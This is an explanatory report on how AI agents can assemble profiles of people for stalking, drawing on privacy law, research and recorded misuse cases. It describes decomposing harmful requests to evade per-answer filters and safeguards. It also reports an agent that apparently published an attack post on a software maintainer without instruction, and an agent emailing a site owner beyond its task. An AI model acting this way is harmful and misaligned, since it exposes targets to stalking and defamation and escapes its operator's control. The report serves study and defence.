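The remedy covers results for searches on a person's name, so an agent could still find the notice by reading the newspaper's own archive or using another query. Obscurity also depended on the cost of gathering information, and agents remove much of that cost. Chen and colleagues put the price of a detailed profile at under $3.

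Obscurity never protected everyone equally. It did little for people whose pursuers could afford a private detective, and it also shielded dishonest landlords and officials from the people they had wronged. Cheap searches help those victims as well as stalkers, so losing obscurity is harmful mainly when the searcher is dangerous to the person found.

### The mosaic theory and its missing line

American courts have had to decide whether many small acts of surveillance can add up to one large intrusion. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. Judges used to assess each step of an investigation separately, and following a car on a public road did not count as a search. In 2010, an appeals court in Washington ruled that tracking a suspect's car with GPS for about four weeks was a search, even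 though each journey was open to public view. A month of journeys reveals a person's habits, and two visits considered together can reveal something that neither would alone.

This became known as the mosaic theory. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, explains that police might need a warrant to track a car for three months even if they could track it for three minutes without one. The Supreme Court moved in the same direction. Five justices accepted that people can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements when the Court reviewed the Washington case in 2012 as *United States v. Jones*. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a suspect's phone-location records was a search.

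Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, makes the best-known case against the mosaic theory. He argues that it would force courts to answer many new and difficult questions, and that they should go back to judging each step separately. His objection is a serious one for police officers. If each hour of watching is lawful but enough hours together make a search, nobody can tell an officer which hour crosses the line, and lawful watching on Monday may become part of an unlawful search by Friday.

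Defenders of the mosaic theory have proposed several ways to decide how much surveillance is too much. Slobogin (2013), in *Making the Most of US v Jones in a Surveillance Society*, would leave the decision to legislators and offers a model statute based on proportionality, under which more intrusive surveillance needs a stronger justification. Bellovin (2014), in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, describes how he and his colleagues used machine learning to look for the point at which a mosaic forms. Such a test could show when location data begins to predict a person's life, but someone would still have to decide how much prediction to allow. *The Mosaic Theory’s Two Steps*, a survey of lower-court decisions after *Carpenter*, treats the uncertainty as less of a problem and suggests that the law improves when judges have to explain, case by case, why a type of data should be private.

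In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court gave a different answer in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained from Google the locations of phones near the scene, including two hours of movements for some of them. The government argued that two hours reveal too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed because even a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be revealing. It added that constitutional protection does not begin only when an intrusion "goes too far", and that police were choosing their two hours from a record of everything.

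The Court also used an objection like Kerr's against the government. If officers could freely take six hours of data, it asked, could one take the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30? *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, from the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice, because courts will rarely need to add up small pieces if two hours of data are already enough. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked why two hours of digital tracking should differ from an officer tailing the suspect for two hours. The majority answered that a phone goes where a police car cannot, including into private homes.

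The ruling restrains governments, so it would not stop Varga. Its reasoning is also hard to apply to him. The Court did not have to decide how much collection was too much, because Google already held the complete record and any access to it was an intrusion. Adler's details were spread across several companies until the agent combined them. Anyone supervising the agent still has to decide at which step the collection becomes unacceptable, which is the difficulty Kerr identified.

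### Requests that are safe only one at a time

Computer scientists have stated the problem more formally. Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark on a condition that fits on two lines. With I for the user's instruction and o₁ to o_n for the pages the agent reads,

harm(I) = false, and harm(o_i) = false for every i,

harm(I, o₁, …, o_n) = true.

Here, an action is harmful if a careful human reader would judge it harmful to the person it is done for. For stalking, the definition must instead cover harm to the person the user is looking for. A set of requests then achieves a harmful goal together, although no single request does so alone.

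Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to chatbots in *LLM Censorship*, before agents were common. They pointed out that a user can ask for innocent pieces of a program in separate conversations and join them into something malicious. A filter that checks each reply separately would find nothing to block. The user needs to know how the pieces fit together, unless an agent does the planning.

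*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents acted for different people at a university. An adversary had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about one weekday, then combined the replies. The professor's agent disclosed his availability in every run. Some attempts to reconstruct the full week failed, but only because the agents made mistakes relaying or recording the replies. This is strong evidence that an agent may miss a pattern spread over several conversations. The harm was not purely compositional, however, because the professor's agent also named the events in his calendar, which a reviewer could have identified as a problem from a single reply.

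The students' agents often refused a second kind of request, in which a student asked a mutual acquaintance to host a gathering and invite a target without revealing who was behind it. The experimenters still considered these refusals unreliable, given what one success could lead to. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies the same weakness among cooperating agents and tests two defences. In one, each agent considers whether the person asking might be hostile. In the other, the agents vote on risky questions.

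### What a filter on single answers can guarantee

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a filter can protect if it checks one answer at a time. It distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden text, which a filter can recognise. An inferential adversary only wants to become more certain of the answer to a forbidden question, and may do so without ever receiving a forbidden text.

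To measure his progress, let p₀ be his confidence in the correct answer before he questions the model and p₁ his confidence afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

A rise in the adversary's chance of picking the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9 leaks 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but leaks only about 0.03 bits, because the adversary is still almost certain to be wrong.

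The team tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about dangerous scientific knowledge. A small model broke each question into innocent-looking ones, put those to a larger model protected by filters, and combined the replies. This method leaked more information than a conventional attempt to trick the larger model in all four comparisons, although one of the differences could have been due to chance. On average, the filters flagged at most 0.34 of the roughly six interactions in each attack.

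The central theorem concerns a filter that limits the expected leakage from any one answer to ε. Over k answers, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total is at most

kε + D,

where D accounts for connections between the answers. If the answers are linked only through the secret itself, D is zero, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of questions. A limit of 0.1 bits an answer allows up to 2 bits over 20 answers. The filter cannot correct for this by remembering earlier answers, because the theorem assumes that the user can ask each question in a fresh conversation.

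D matters when answers reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose one answer says that Adler lives in the same building as her choir's treasurer, and another gives the treasurer's address. To someone who knows neither fact, each answer alone reveals nothing about where Adler lives, but together they reveal her address. The theorem shows that keeping each answer within a safe limit does not by itself make the conversation safe. It gives only an upper bound on what an adversary could learn, so it does not prove that every adversary will learn this much.

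A company could tighten the limit on each answer until even the total leak is small, but honest users would then get fewer real answers. One filter that Glukhov and colleagues analyse gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. It sets t to ε, the limit per answer, divided by the most that any single answer could leak. If that maximum is 2 bits and the company wants no more than 2 bits to leak over 20 unconnected answers, ε must be 0.1 bits and t is 0.05. Wherever the filter applies, users then get a real answer to one question in 20 on average.

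The team also proved a limit on how much an honest user can learn through any filter, however clever, that keeps leakage below ε. She can still learn a good deal if her question has little to do with the forbidden one, but the limit shrinks towards ε if she wants exactly the fact that the adversary wants. Someone who asks an agent for a cake recipe would lose little, but a sister who has mislaid Adler's address would learn little from the agent, because she wants the same fact as Varga.

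Applying these results requires a list of forbidden questions and a set of assumptions about what adversaries already know, and no company has a complete version of either. The results describe the trade-off but don't determine where to set it. Glukhov and colleagues compare this problem to earlier privacy research. Researchers first deleted names from datasets but found, as Sweeney did, that the remaining facts still identified people. They then developed differential privacy, which adds measured noise to published results so that one person's data barely affects them. This works well for statistics about a city but not for a street address, because the noise would make the address useless to a relative who wants it for an honest reason.

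### Lawful users of the same chain

A process server, who delivers court papers, may need to find people who have moved to avoid her. She might use the same kinds of services as Varga, in the same order, and become just as certain of an address that someone wanted to hide from her. Contextual integrity gives a reason to treat her differently. Courts cannot decide cases fairly unless defendants hear about them, so people broadly accept that their addresses may be used for this. A journalist looking for an official who will not answer questions can appeal to a similar public purpose, but that appeal is weaker if the journalist is looking for a bereaved family's home.

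People searching for lost relatives are the most difficult group. A man who has lost touch with his sister and a man whose sister has fled from him can send an agent the same request, and the second may sincerely believe that they just lost touch. Some family-tracing charities contact the person they find and pass on an address only if that person agrees. An agent could similarly forward a letter without revealing the address. A brother who had only lost touch would lose little, and Varga would not learn where Adler lives, although he could still send her an unwelcome letter. This would not help the process server, because she has to reach people who would not agree to be found.

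Survivors of stalking have a reason to run the chain on themselves. A woman who has moved away from a violent partner needs to know what he could find, and an agent that refused all such requests would leave her knowing less than he does. Chen and colleagues built their profiling system partly so that people could audit their own exposure. The same system imitates a hostile stranger, and it would work equally well for Varga if he entered Adler's name as his own. An agent that offers such audits therefore needs some proof that the user is the person in the profile.

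Zhou and colleagues pair each harmful task with a "benign twin", which has the same workflow but one changed fact that makes the action safe. An agent that refuses both has not recognised the danger. The process server is in effect Varga's benign twin. But while an agent in the benchmark can find the deciding fact on one of the pages it reads, the deciding fact in a request for an address is often the user's purpose, which may appear nowhere in the trajectory.

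The chain of calls shows what a user can now do, but not what he intends. An action changes the odds that a user is a stalker rather than a process server only if one group does it more often than the other. Varga's agent bought an advertisement that only one woman would understand, which a process server would have no reason to do.

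## How well AI agents assemble a profile of a person

Varga's agent had an easy task, because one paid report and one public profile supplied nearly everything it needed. Most people's information is spread across more sources, and an agent has to find it and match it to the right person. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well agents do this. In October 2025, Mireshghallah and Li found that 0.2% of the published work they reviewed dealt with gathering scattered facts about individuals. Most experiments since then have used volunteers, because investigating people without their consent could cause the harm the researchers want to study.

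### The working loop

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is the gathering of information from public sources. An analyst working manually runs searches, opens pages, discards most of them and reconciles the information in the rest. Lin, Pi and colleagues describe an agent that does all of this given only a name in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*. Their only subjects were members of their own team.

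The agent first notes any details about the target in the request, such as a city or an occupation, so it can compare later results with them. It then searches, discards irrelevant results, and stores each remaining fact with the page it came from. After every round it looks for gaps and contradictions and plans the next searches around them, so a fact from one round can become a search term in the next. Once it has enough, it writes a report that links its statements to their evidence. Those links help a reader check the report, but they don't guarantee that it is right. Lin and colleagues point to earlier research in which AI systems cited pages that did not support what they had written.

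The hardest step is deciding whether two records concern the same person. Statisticians call this record linkage, and their basic rule is that agreement on a rare detail counts for more than agreement on a common one. Suppose a country has 20 women named Ruth Adler, and the agent knows that the one it wants sings in a choir. It finds a page about a Ruth Adler who does. Before it read the page, the odds that this was the right woman were 1 to 19. If one woman in 50 sings in a choir, the match multiplies those odds by 50:

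1/19 × 50 ≈ 2.6.

That is a probability of about 72%, so an agent that accepted such matches would pick the wrong woman more than one time in four. If the page also lists the right district, and one woman in 40 lives there, the odds rise to about 105 to 1 and the probability to 99%. This calculation again assumes that the details are independent.

Lin and colleagues' system resolves conflicts with simple rules where it can, such as how many separate sources support a fact, and leaves the rest to a language model. A wrong match does more damage than a wrong fact. Once the agent has added a namesake's employer to Adler's record, the namesake's other pages will fit that record better than Adler's own pages do, and each one will seem to confirm the last. The team tries to prevent this "identity drift" by comparing new results with the original description of the target. It reports that a clean-up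 stage reduced contradictions caused by old jobs, alternative names and duplicate entries. But the findings are qualitative and come from a few computer scientists investigating themselves, so they don't show how often an agent would confuse two strangers.

Agents can also get a profile wrong by guessing. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models a username on X and asked for the owner's age, gender, social class or political leaning. They tested the accounts of 1,384 people who had earlier answered a survey and 48 accounts they had created, 21 of which X suspended before the test ended. The models did reasonably well overall. But the invented accounts had few posts and no network of contacts, so the models relied on names and profile pictures, and their guesses about gender and politics showed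 some bias that largely disappeared with the real accounts. A person who posts little in order to avoid someone would look more like the invented accounts, so an agent's guesses about her may be among its worst.

### A contest with professional investigators

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more capable agent on far more people. The agent started with a name and enough extra information to rule out namesakes, then searched, tested its guesses and wrote a dossier with almost no human help. It could use any source that the public can query online. Antipov (2026) writes that these sources include social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data (*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab).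 The agent had no access to closed government or company systems. Because it could use paid data services, this experiment is closer to the Adler case than most of the others.

A Chinese press report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), adds that the project went through ethics review, that the volunteers gave informed consent, and that the researchers have not released the agent. The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100.

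Of the volunteers, 89 read their dossiers in full and filled in a questionnaire. On average, they rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work. That would cost about $2,160 at $72 an hour, the average rate the team paid professional investigators. The median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings. About 80% saw at least one finding that stood out, but press accounts differ on why. Antipov writes that the volunteers thought it extremely hard to find, while 爱范儿 writes that it shocked them.

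Some of the findings were intimate. One dossier gave the dates of a volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner. The dates overlapped, which exposed an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden. Another gave a home address the agent had inferred from a clue in the family's email address. "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet," that volunteer wrote. A third described how the volunteer's father had disappeared, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

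Paleka and colleagues picked these examples because they were surprising, and they write that the agent finds affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses "occasionally". The address matters most for someone like Varga, and a high accuracy score doesn't mean the agent found it, because a profile can be right about a woman's schools, jobs and cousins without including where she lives.

The ratings also depend on the volunteers' impressions, so the team compared the agent with three professional investigators on a fixed set of 88 questions. The questions were about seven volunteers and covered subjects such as family ties, romantic relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services. They spent about four hours on each investigation and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same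 score for $16. With an average budget of $70 it answered 78% correctly, and it found answers to 15 questions that all three investigators had failed to answer.

The price difference is better established than the agent's lead in the score. The investigators stopped after about four hours and might have caught up with more time. They also could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources, which ruled out much of their usual work. The sample was only seven people, and the questions about each person are connected, since one good source may answer several. These limits do not account for the eighteen-fold difference in price. An investigator who reached 55% in a quarter of the time would still have cost $71, more than four times as much as the agent.

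An investigator can also ask why a client wants the information and turn him away, so Varga would have had to explain himself to a professional. Whether an agent would similarly hinder someone depends on how readily it refuses such requests.

### Errors, harm and decoys

Almost all the volunteers who rated their dossiers, 97%, found at least one mistake. This is compatible with a high accuracy score, because the dossiers were so long. A detailed check of 20 of them found that about 3% of the statements were false, while another 2% could not be settled either way. If every statement has an independent 3% chance of being false, the chance that a dossier with n statements contains at least one false one is

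1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which reaches 97% when n is about 115. A text of 12,800 words probably contains several times that many statements, so a dossier with no mistakes at all would be a rarity.

In one dossier, the agent listed a family cat's Facebook page as that of the volunteer's sister. In another, it falsely claimed that the volunteer had exaggerated professional achievements, and the volunteer said that such a claim could end a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements that were assessed could have done serious harm. If that share applies to the 3% of statements that were false, about one statement in 250 would be both false and seriously damaging, and a reader would have no easy way to tell which.

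True statements also worried people. When asked about their dossiers as a whole, 27% of the volunteers thought they could seriously harm them or people close to them. This figure could be too low, because people with a great deal to hide have a good reason not to volunteer. It could also be too high, since more than a third of the people profiled did not complete the questionnaire, and those with dull dossiers may have been the most likely to give up.

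One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting small, reversible falsehoods online. These included thanking an invented girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper, changing a birth year and home town on social media, and altering the dates of an internship. The agent compared its sources and wrote in the dossier that the target was engaged in deliberate light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent use 5% more of its budget on checking. This was a test on one person, so it is weak evidence of how decoys work in general. More thorough deception might succeed, but it would also mislead the friends and employers the person wants to reach.

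Deleting material also offers limited protection. Chen and colleagues examined cases in which AI search features on social platforms kept showing details about people, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone. They reported their findings to the platforms, and only one indicated that it planned to act.

### Why researchers are easy to profile

Earlier in 2026, Chen and colleagues compared their own agent with human experts at profiling 30 researchers who had agreed to take part. The agent started with the kind of information found on academic websites, typically a full name and an employer. In its best configuration, it found about 96 facts per person, of which about 93% were correct. The human experts found about 15 facts per person in roughly 18 minutes.

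The best configuration took about 21 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives a time of "within 10 minutes". That was slightly slower than the experts, so the agent's advantage was in how much it found. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven wrong ones. Six times as many facts also need not mean six times as much danger, because the title of a conference paper counts the same as the name of someone's child.

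Academics are unusually easy to profile. Universities publish their names, photographs, email addresses and career histories, and every paper adds a dated list of colleagues. These details help an agent tell one person from another, the step where it is most likely to fail. An agent would have far less to match for a care worker with a common name and a private social media account. Chen and colleagues' results show how well agents can profile people whose jobs reward visibility, and probably overstate what the same agent would find about Adler.

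### Putting a name to an account

Other experiments start instead with an anonymous account and ask an agent to identify the person behind it. This matters to people who have escaped a stalker, because a pseudonym may be the only way they can safely keep talking to others online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) lists a stalker looking for a victim's account among the threats it considers.

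To avoid unmasking people who were really anonymous, the team tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search then tried to identify the person. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%), gave 25 wrong names, and declined to guess in most of the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

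The agent correctly named 67% of all targets (its recall), and 90% of the answers it gave were right (its precision). Both figures come from people who had already published their identities, and Lermen and colleagues accept that such people are much easier to find than most pseudonymous users. They expect recall to fall for more careful users but see no reason why wrong guesses should become more common.

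Even if they are right about that, precision would fall. The agent gave a wrong name for about 7% of its targets. If that rate held for a more cautious group and the agent gave the right name for only 10% of them, it would produce about seven wrong names for every ten right ones, and precision would drop from 90% to below 60%. A stalker who acted on those results would often pursue someone who had nothing to do with the account.

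On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%. The team also built a system for comparing large numbers of accounts without an agent browsing the web. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method. At the same precision, it matched only 2.8% on a harder task, linking the same people across different film communities on Reddit, where people reveal far less about who they are than when they discuss their careers.

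Some of the targets had expected anonymity. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the person interviewed. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 of the interviews and believe they named nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly. Both Li and Lermen's team had to judge the matches themselves, so neither success rate is certain. The scientists' published papers were also very distinctive clues, which most people don't have.

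*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) avoids new targets by testing agents on datasets that companies released long ago, such as AOL's search logs and Netflix's film ratings. It withholds the identities and the evidence that could lead to them.

### Putting a name to a phone or a face

The location records that brokers sell usually don't include names. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether AI agents could work out whose records they were. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, if they had one. They modeled the gaps and inaccuracies in this data on a real broker's dataset, but did not try to identify anyone in that dataset.

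The researchers' agents searched public web sources for a named person who matched the places in the record. They gave names for 19 of the 43 volunteers and were right about 18. The search cost an average of $2.24 per person and took an average of 17 minutes. The researchers had searched the web themselves and concluded that only 25 of the volunteers could be named, so the agents correctly identified 72% of those 25 and 42% of the whole group. People who share a building with many others are harder to single out, and some of the volunteers had little or no presence online.

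The agents made so few wrong identifications partly because the team had designed them to stop when the evidence was weak. In two of the cases they missed, they had found the right name but rejected it as unproven. In two others, they narrowed the search to the correct household. A less scrupulous user might have acted on any of these four results.

Thees and colleagues compare their work with a 2007 study by the computer scientist John Krumm, who used a telephone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers from two weeks of their real GPS records. The two studies used different kinds of data from different countries, so comparing their figures gives only a rough measure of progress. The figures still suggest that the main obstacle used to be the labour and poor tools involved in linking a place to a name, and that agents have removed much of that obstacle.

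In 2024, before agents could do most of this unaided, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, which connected camera-equipped smart glasses to face search, people-search sites and a language model that combined the results. Looking at a stranger could bring up a name and sometimes a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives. The students tried it on people they met on public transport and talked to some of them as if they already knew each other. They did not release the software, and they published advice on how to opt out of the services it used.

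I-XRAY showed that the services could be combined, but not how often the result was right, because it came with no success rate. In September 2026, *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina) reported that Clearview, known for selling face recognition to police, was testing a similar commercial tool that extends a face match to possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

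### How often the models refused

Most of these experiments needed a commercial model to comply with the request, and compliance varied. Lin and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT's research mode often refused when asked directly to compile a profile of a person, but the team's own agent could still assemble one. Alizadeh and colleagues asked only for one characteristic of a username's owner, and report that the GPT and Llama models they tested never refused. In Chen and colleagues' tests, most models stopped refusing once they had web search.

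The wording of the task may explain part of the difference, since "compile a profile of this person" sounds more sinister than a question about someone's likely age. Li got past safeguards by breaking the task into smaller steps. Lermen and colleagues did not need to do that to name scientists from the same interviews. However, 22 of their 33 attempts ended in a refusal or without a guess, and they count the two together, so it is impossible to tell how many were refusals.

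After seeing what such an agent could find about them, 42% of the volunteers in Paleka and colleagues' study thought that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought that assistants should usually help. According to 爱范儿, the researchers want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as serious misuse and to test new models for this ability before release, much as they test for hacking.

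### What the experiments leave untested

A dossier describes a person's past, so if Adler moved last month, it may list her old address. That error will hardly lower an accuracy score averaged over her whole life. Paleka and colleagues' agent reconstructed some volunteers' earlier travels, but none of these experiments had an agent follow somebody over weeks, notice a move, or work out where she would be on a particular evening. An agent could repeat a cheap search every few days, but its success would depend on how often the target or the people around her put something new online, which no one has measured.

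Thees and colleagues come closest to testing purchased location data, though they used simulated records instead of buying any. Their agents started with one phone's movements and looked for a name, whereas Varga has a name and would have to obtain the data, then find one woman's phone among millions. The Swiss results are therefore more worrying for people who appear in a dataset that someone already holds than for a person in Adler's position.

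No agent in these studies had an advertising budget, and human researchers designed the campaigns in the earlier Facebook and LinkedIn experiments. A dossier might well supply the interests or professional skills that an advertiser needs to target one person. It is still unknown whether an agent could use those details to reach that person with an advertisement on today's platforms without human help.

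The biggest gap in the research is contact with the target, largely because of ethics rules. Thees and colleagues barred their agents from using fake profiles or any other deception, and they say agents are likely to start sending messages to confirm a person's identity. Researchers could ask volunteers to accept unexpected messages, but people who have agreed to an experiment would not feel what Adler felt when she read about her new street.

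Agents sometimes contact people without being told to. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked an agent to analyse a data file on a website, but the site kept returning an error because of too many requests. The agent looked for copies of the file elsewhere, then opened the site owner's résumé to find contact details and drafted or sent an email asking for the data.

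## Recorded cases of AI-assisted tracking and harassment

Evidence of real misuse comes from court papers, press reports and AI companies' published accounts of customers they have banned. In two American stalking prosecutions, the men did the tracking themselves. A chatbot encouraged one of them, and the other built chatbots that impersonated a victim. More recent reports describe tools that gather information about named people, and one agent that apparently attacked a man in public without its operator asking it to.

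### Encouragement

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from near Pittsburgh, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats. According to the Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), he harassed 11 women in at least five states between May and November 2025. Several worked at gyms. He turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, followed women from work, and posted their names, locations and photographs online. Two women obtained protection orders, and he violated both. When businesses banned him or someone reported him to the police, he moved to another city.

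Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports that Dadig used ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend", and that prosecutors alleged it encouraged him to keep making his podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women. CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer indicted for stalking and harassing 11 women* reports that Dadig also said ChatGPT had told him God wanted him to attract an audience and be different from other people. At least some of this is Dadig's own account, so he may have left out what he asked ChatGPT.

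Advice to ignore critics and go to the gym was dangerous for a man who was following women he met at gyms, though it would be harmless for almost anyone else. The public accounts do not show how much of this he had told the chatbot, and he might well have carried on without its approval. Prosecutors' summary of the plea mentions his phone, his podcast, social media and text messages, but no data broker. He met many of the women in person and did not need a data broker to find out where they worked.

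### Impersonation

For about 16 years, James Florence of Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed women he knew, and he started using chatbots only near the end. He had 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to the Department of Justice (2025). The department's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women* records that he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material, and that a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

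The fullest account is the Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which Florence accepted as true. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he created at least three chatbots that posed as one of the women, using her name, her picture and details of her life and job. If a stranger asked where she lived, the chatbot could give her real home address and add, "Why don't you come over?" GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots*, which cites the Guardian, identifies her as a university professor and names two of the platforms he used, CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, which both let users design their own chatbots.

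Florence already had her address without the chatbots' help, and by February 2023 he had published it along with her driving licence and a photograph of her home. He had also impersonated her before, in a 2017 classified advertisement. With the chatbots, he could impersonate her without being at his keyboard, and each stranger who asked could get an invitation that seemed to come from her. She received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers, but Florence had posted her details on at least 15 websites, so nobody can tell how many resulted from the chatbots.

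AI's contribution to the pictures is just as hard to isolate. Prosecutors counted thousands of sexual images that were "fake, AI-generated, or photoshopped", without separating the three. Florence had been making such images since at least 2011, long before image generators were widely available.

Parts of the case look more like Varga's chain. Florence had set up alerts on a data-aggregating website that notified him when the biographical details of two of the women changed. One of them had been friends with him for almost 20 years and had considered him a close friend for much of that time. He also placed classified advertisements, and he used an account with a false name to tell a 17-year-old girl which city she lived in and that he was "nearby". Florence, who had worked for software companies, connected these steps himself over many years. The alerts, an ordinary website feature, automated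 part of tracking the women over time. None of the profiling experiments tested whether an agent could track someone over time.

### Gathering information

AI has a larger role in tools built for doxxing, which means exposing someone's private details. In August 2026 Antipov described how Open Measures, a group that monitors online extremism, had investigated a far-right imageboard whose members organise harassment. The group found discussions of at least three AI doxxing tools that had appeared since October 2025.

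The developers connected existing language models to search services and outside collections of leaked data, rather than training their own models. A user entered a name or another starting point, and the tool looked for email addresses, accounts and locations. Members of the forum tried one tool on real targets and suggested improvements, which its developer gradually added. In March 2026 another developer released what he called a fully autonomous doxxing agent and claimed it could produce a complete dossier from one request.

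Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals. It also found mentions of the tools on another forum and in a Discord channel. The claim of full autonomy comes from the developer. Forum members warned that the models could invent details or mix up different people, and a harassment campaign based on such a report could target the wrong person. Antipov does not describe what happened to the four people.

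These tools have much the same purpose as Varga's agent but depend partly on stolen data. Shutting down the sites that trade in leaked data would weaken these tools but wouldn't affect Varga's agent, because it bought its only report from a lawful seller.

Other tools use only what people have posted in public. 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* describes a website that claims to collect a person's comments from across YouTube. An AI model then builds a profile and guesses where the person lives and what their politics are. The developer says the tool is for the police, but anyone can sign up.

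Clearview's InquiryIQ, a prototype tool for finding a person's addresses and accounts from a face match, is also meant for investigators. In *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, Kimery (2026) sees it as a move from recognising faces towards investigating identities. If the face match is wrong, all the later searches may concern the wrong person, yet the finished profile could still look convincing.

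According to Lacsina, who draws on reporting by WIRED, Clearview says it has not released the tool to police and that a human would have to verify the results. The company calls the tool an "analyst assistant" and argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators found information. Such a record would be better than an officer's unrecorded browsing if someone other than the officer checks it. It would not address misuse by private users of similar tools, because they have no supervisor.

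AI companies' own threat reports deal mostly with governments and people working for them. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT for help with code and sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese authorities reports about protests in Western countries. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who asked for help with a planning document for a system to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. The request does not show that anyone built the system.

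A February 2026 report from OpenAI dealt more directly with harassment. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign in which human operators intimidated critics of the government. In one episode, the operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident living in the United States.

These reports are useful evidence of what some customers wanted, but they don't reliably show how common each kind of misuse is. Each company sees only what happens on its own products and chooses which cases to publish. A state campaign that uses many accounts also leaves more evidence for investigators to find than a man asking about one woman.

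### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The project requires human involvement in new contributions, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. Willison (2026) writes that the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for prejudice. It also accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

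In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh examines who was responsible for the agent's post about him, which was about 1,100 words long and combined research with obvious factual errors. The agent's operator later contacted him anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates the contact to mid-February and reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software.

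The operator said the agent's job was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents, and had its own accounts. The operator supervised it with messages of five to ten words and usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported a comment on its work. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to act more professionally and kept it running for six days after the post appeared.

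The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to leak private information. It contained no order to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about not backing down had appeared.

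Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted an AI for it in an ordinary chat. The timing favours the first explanation, because the code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. The agent's style also differed from the operator's.

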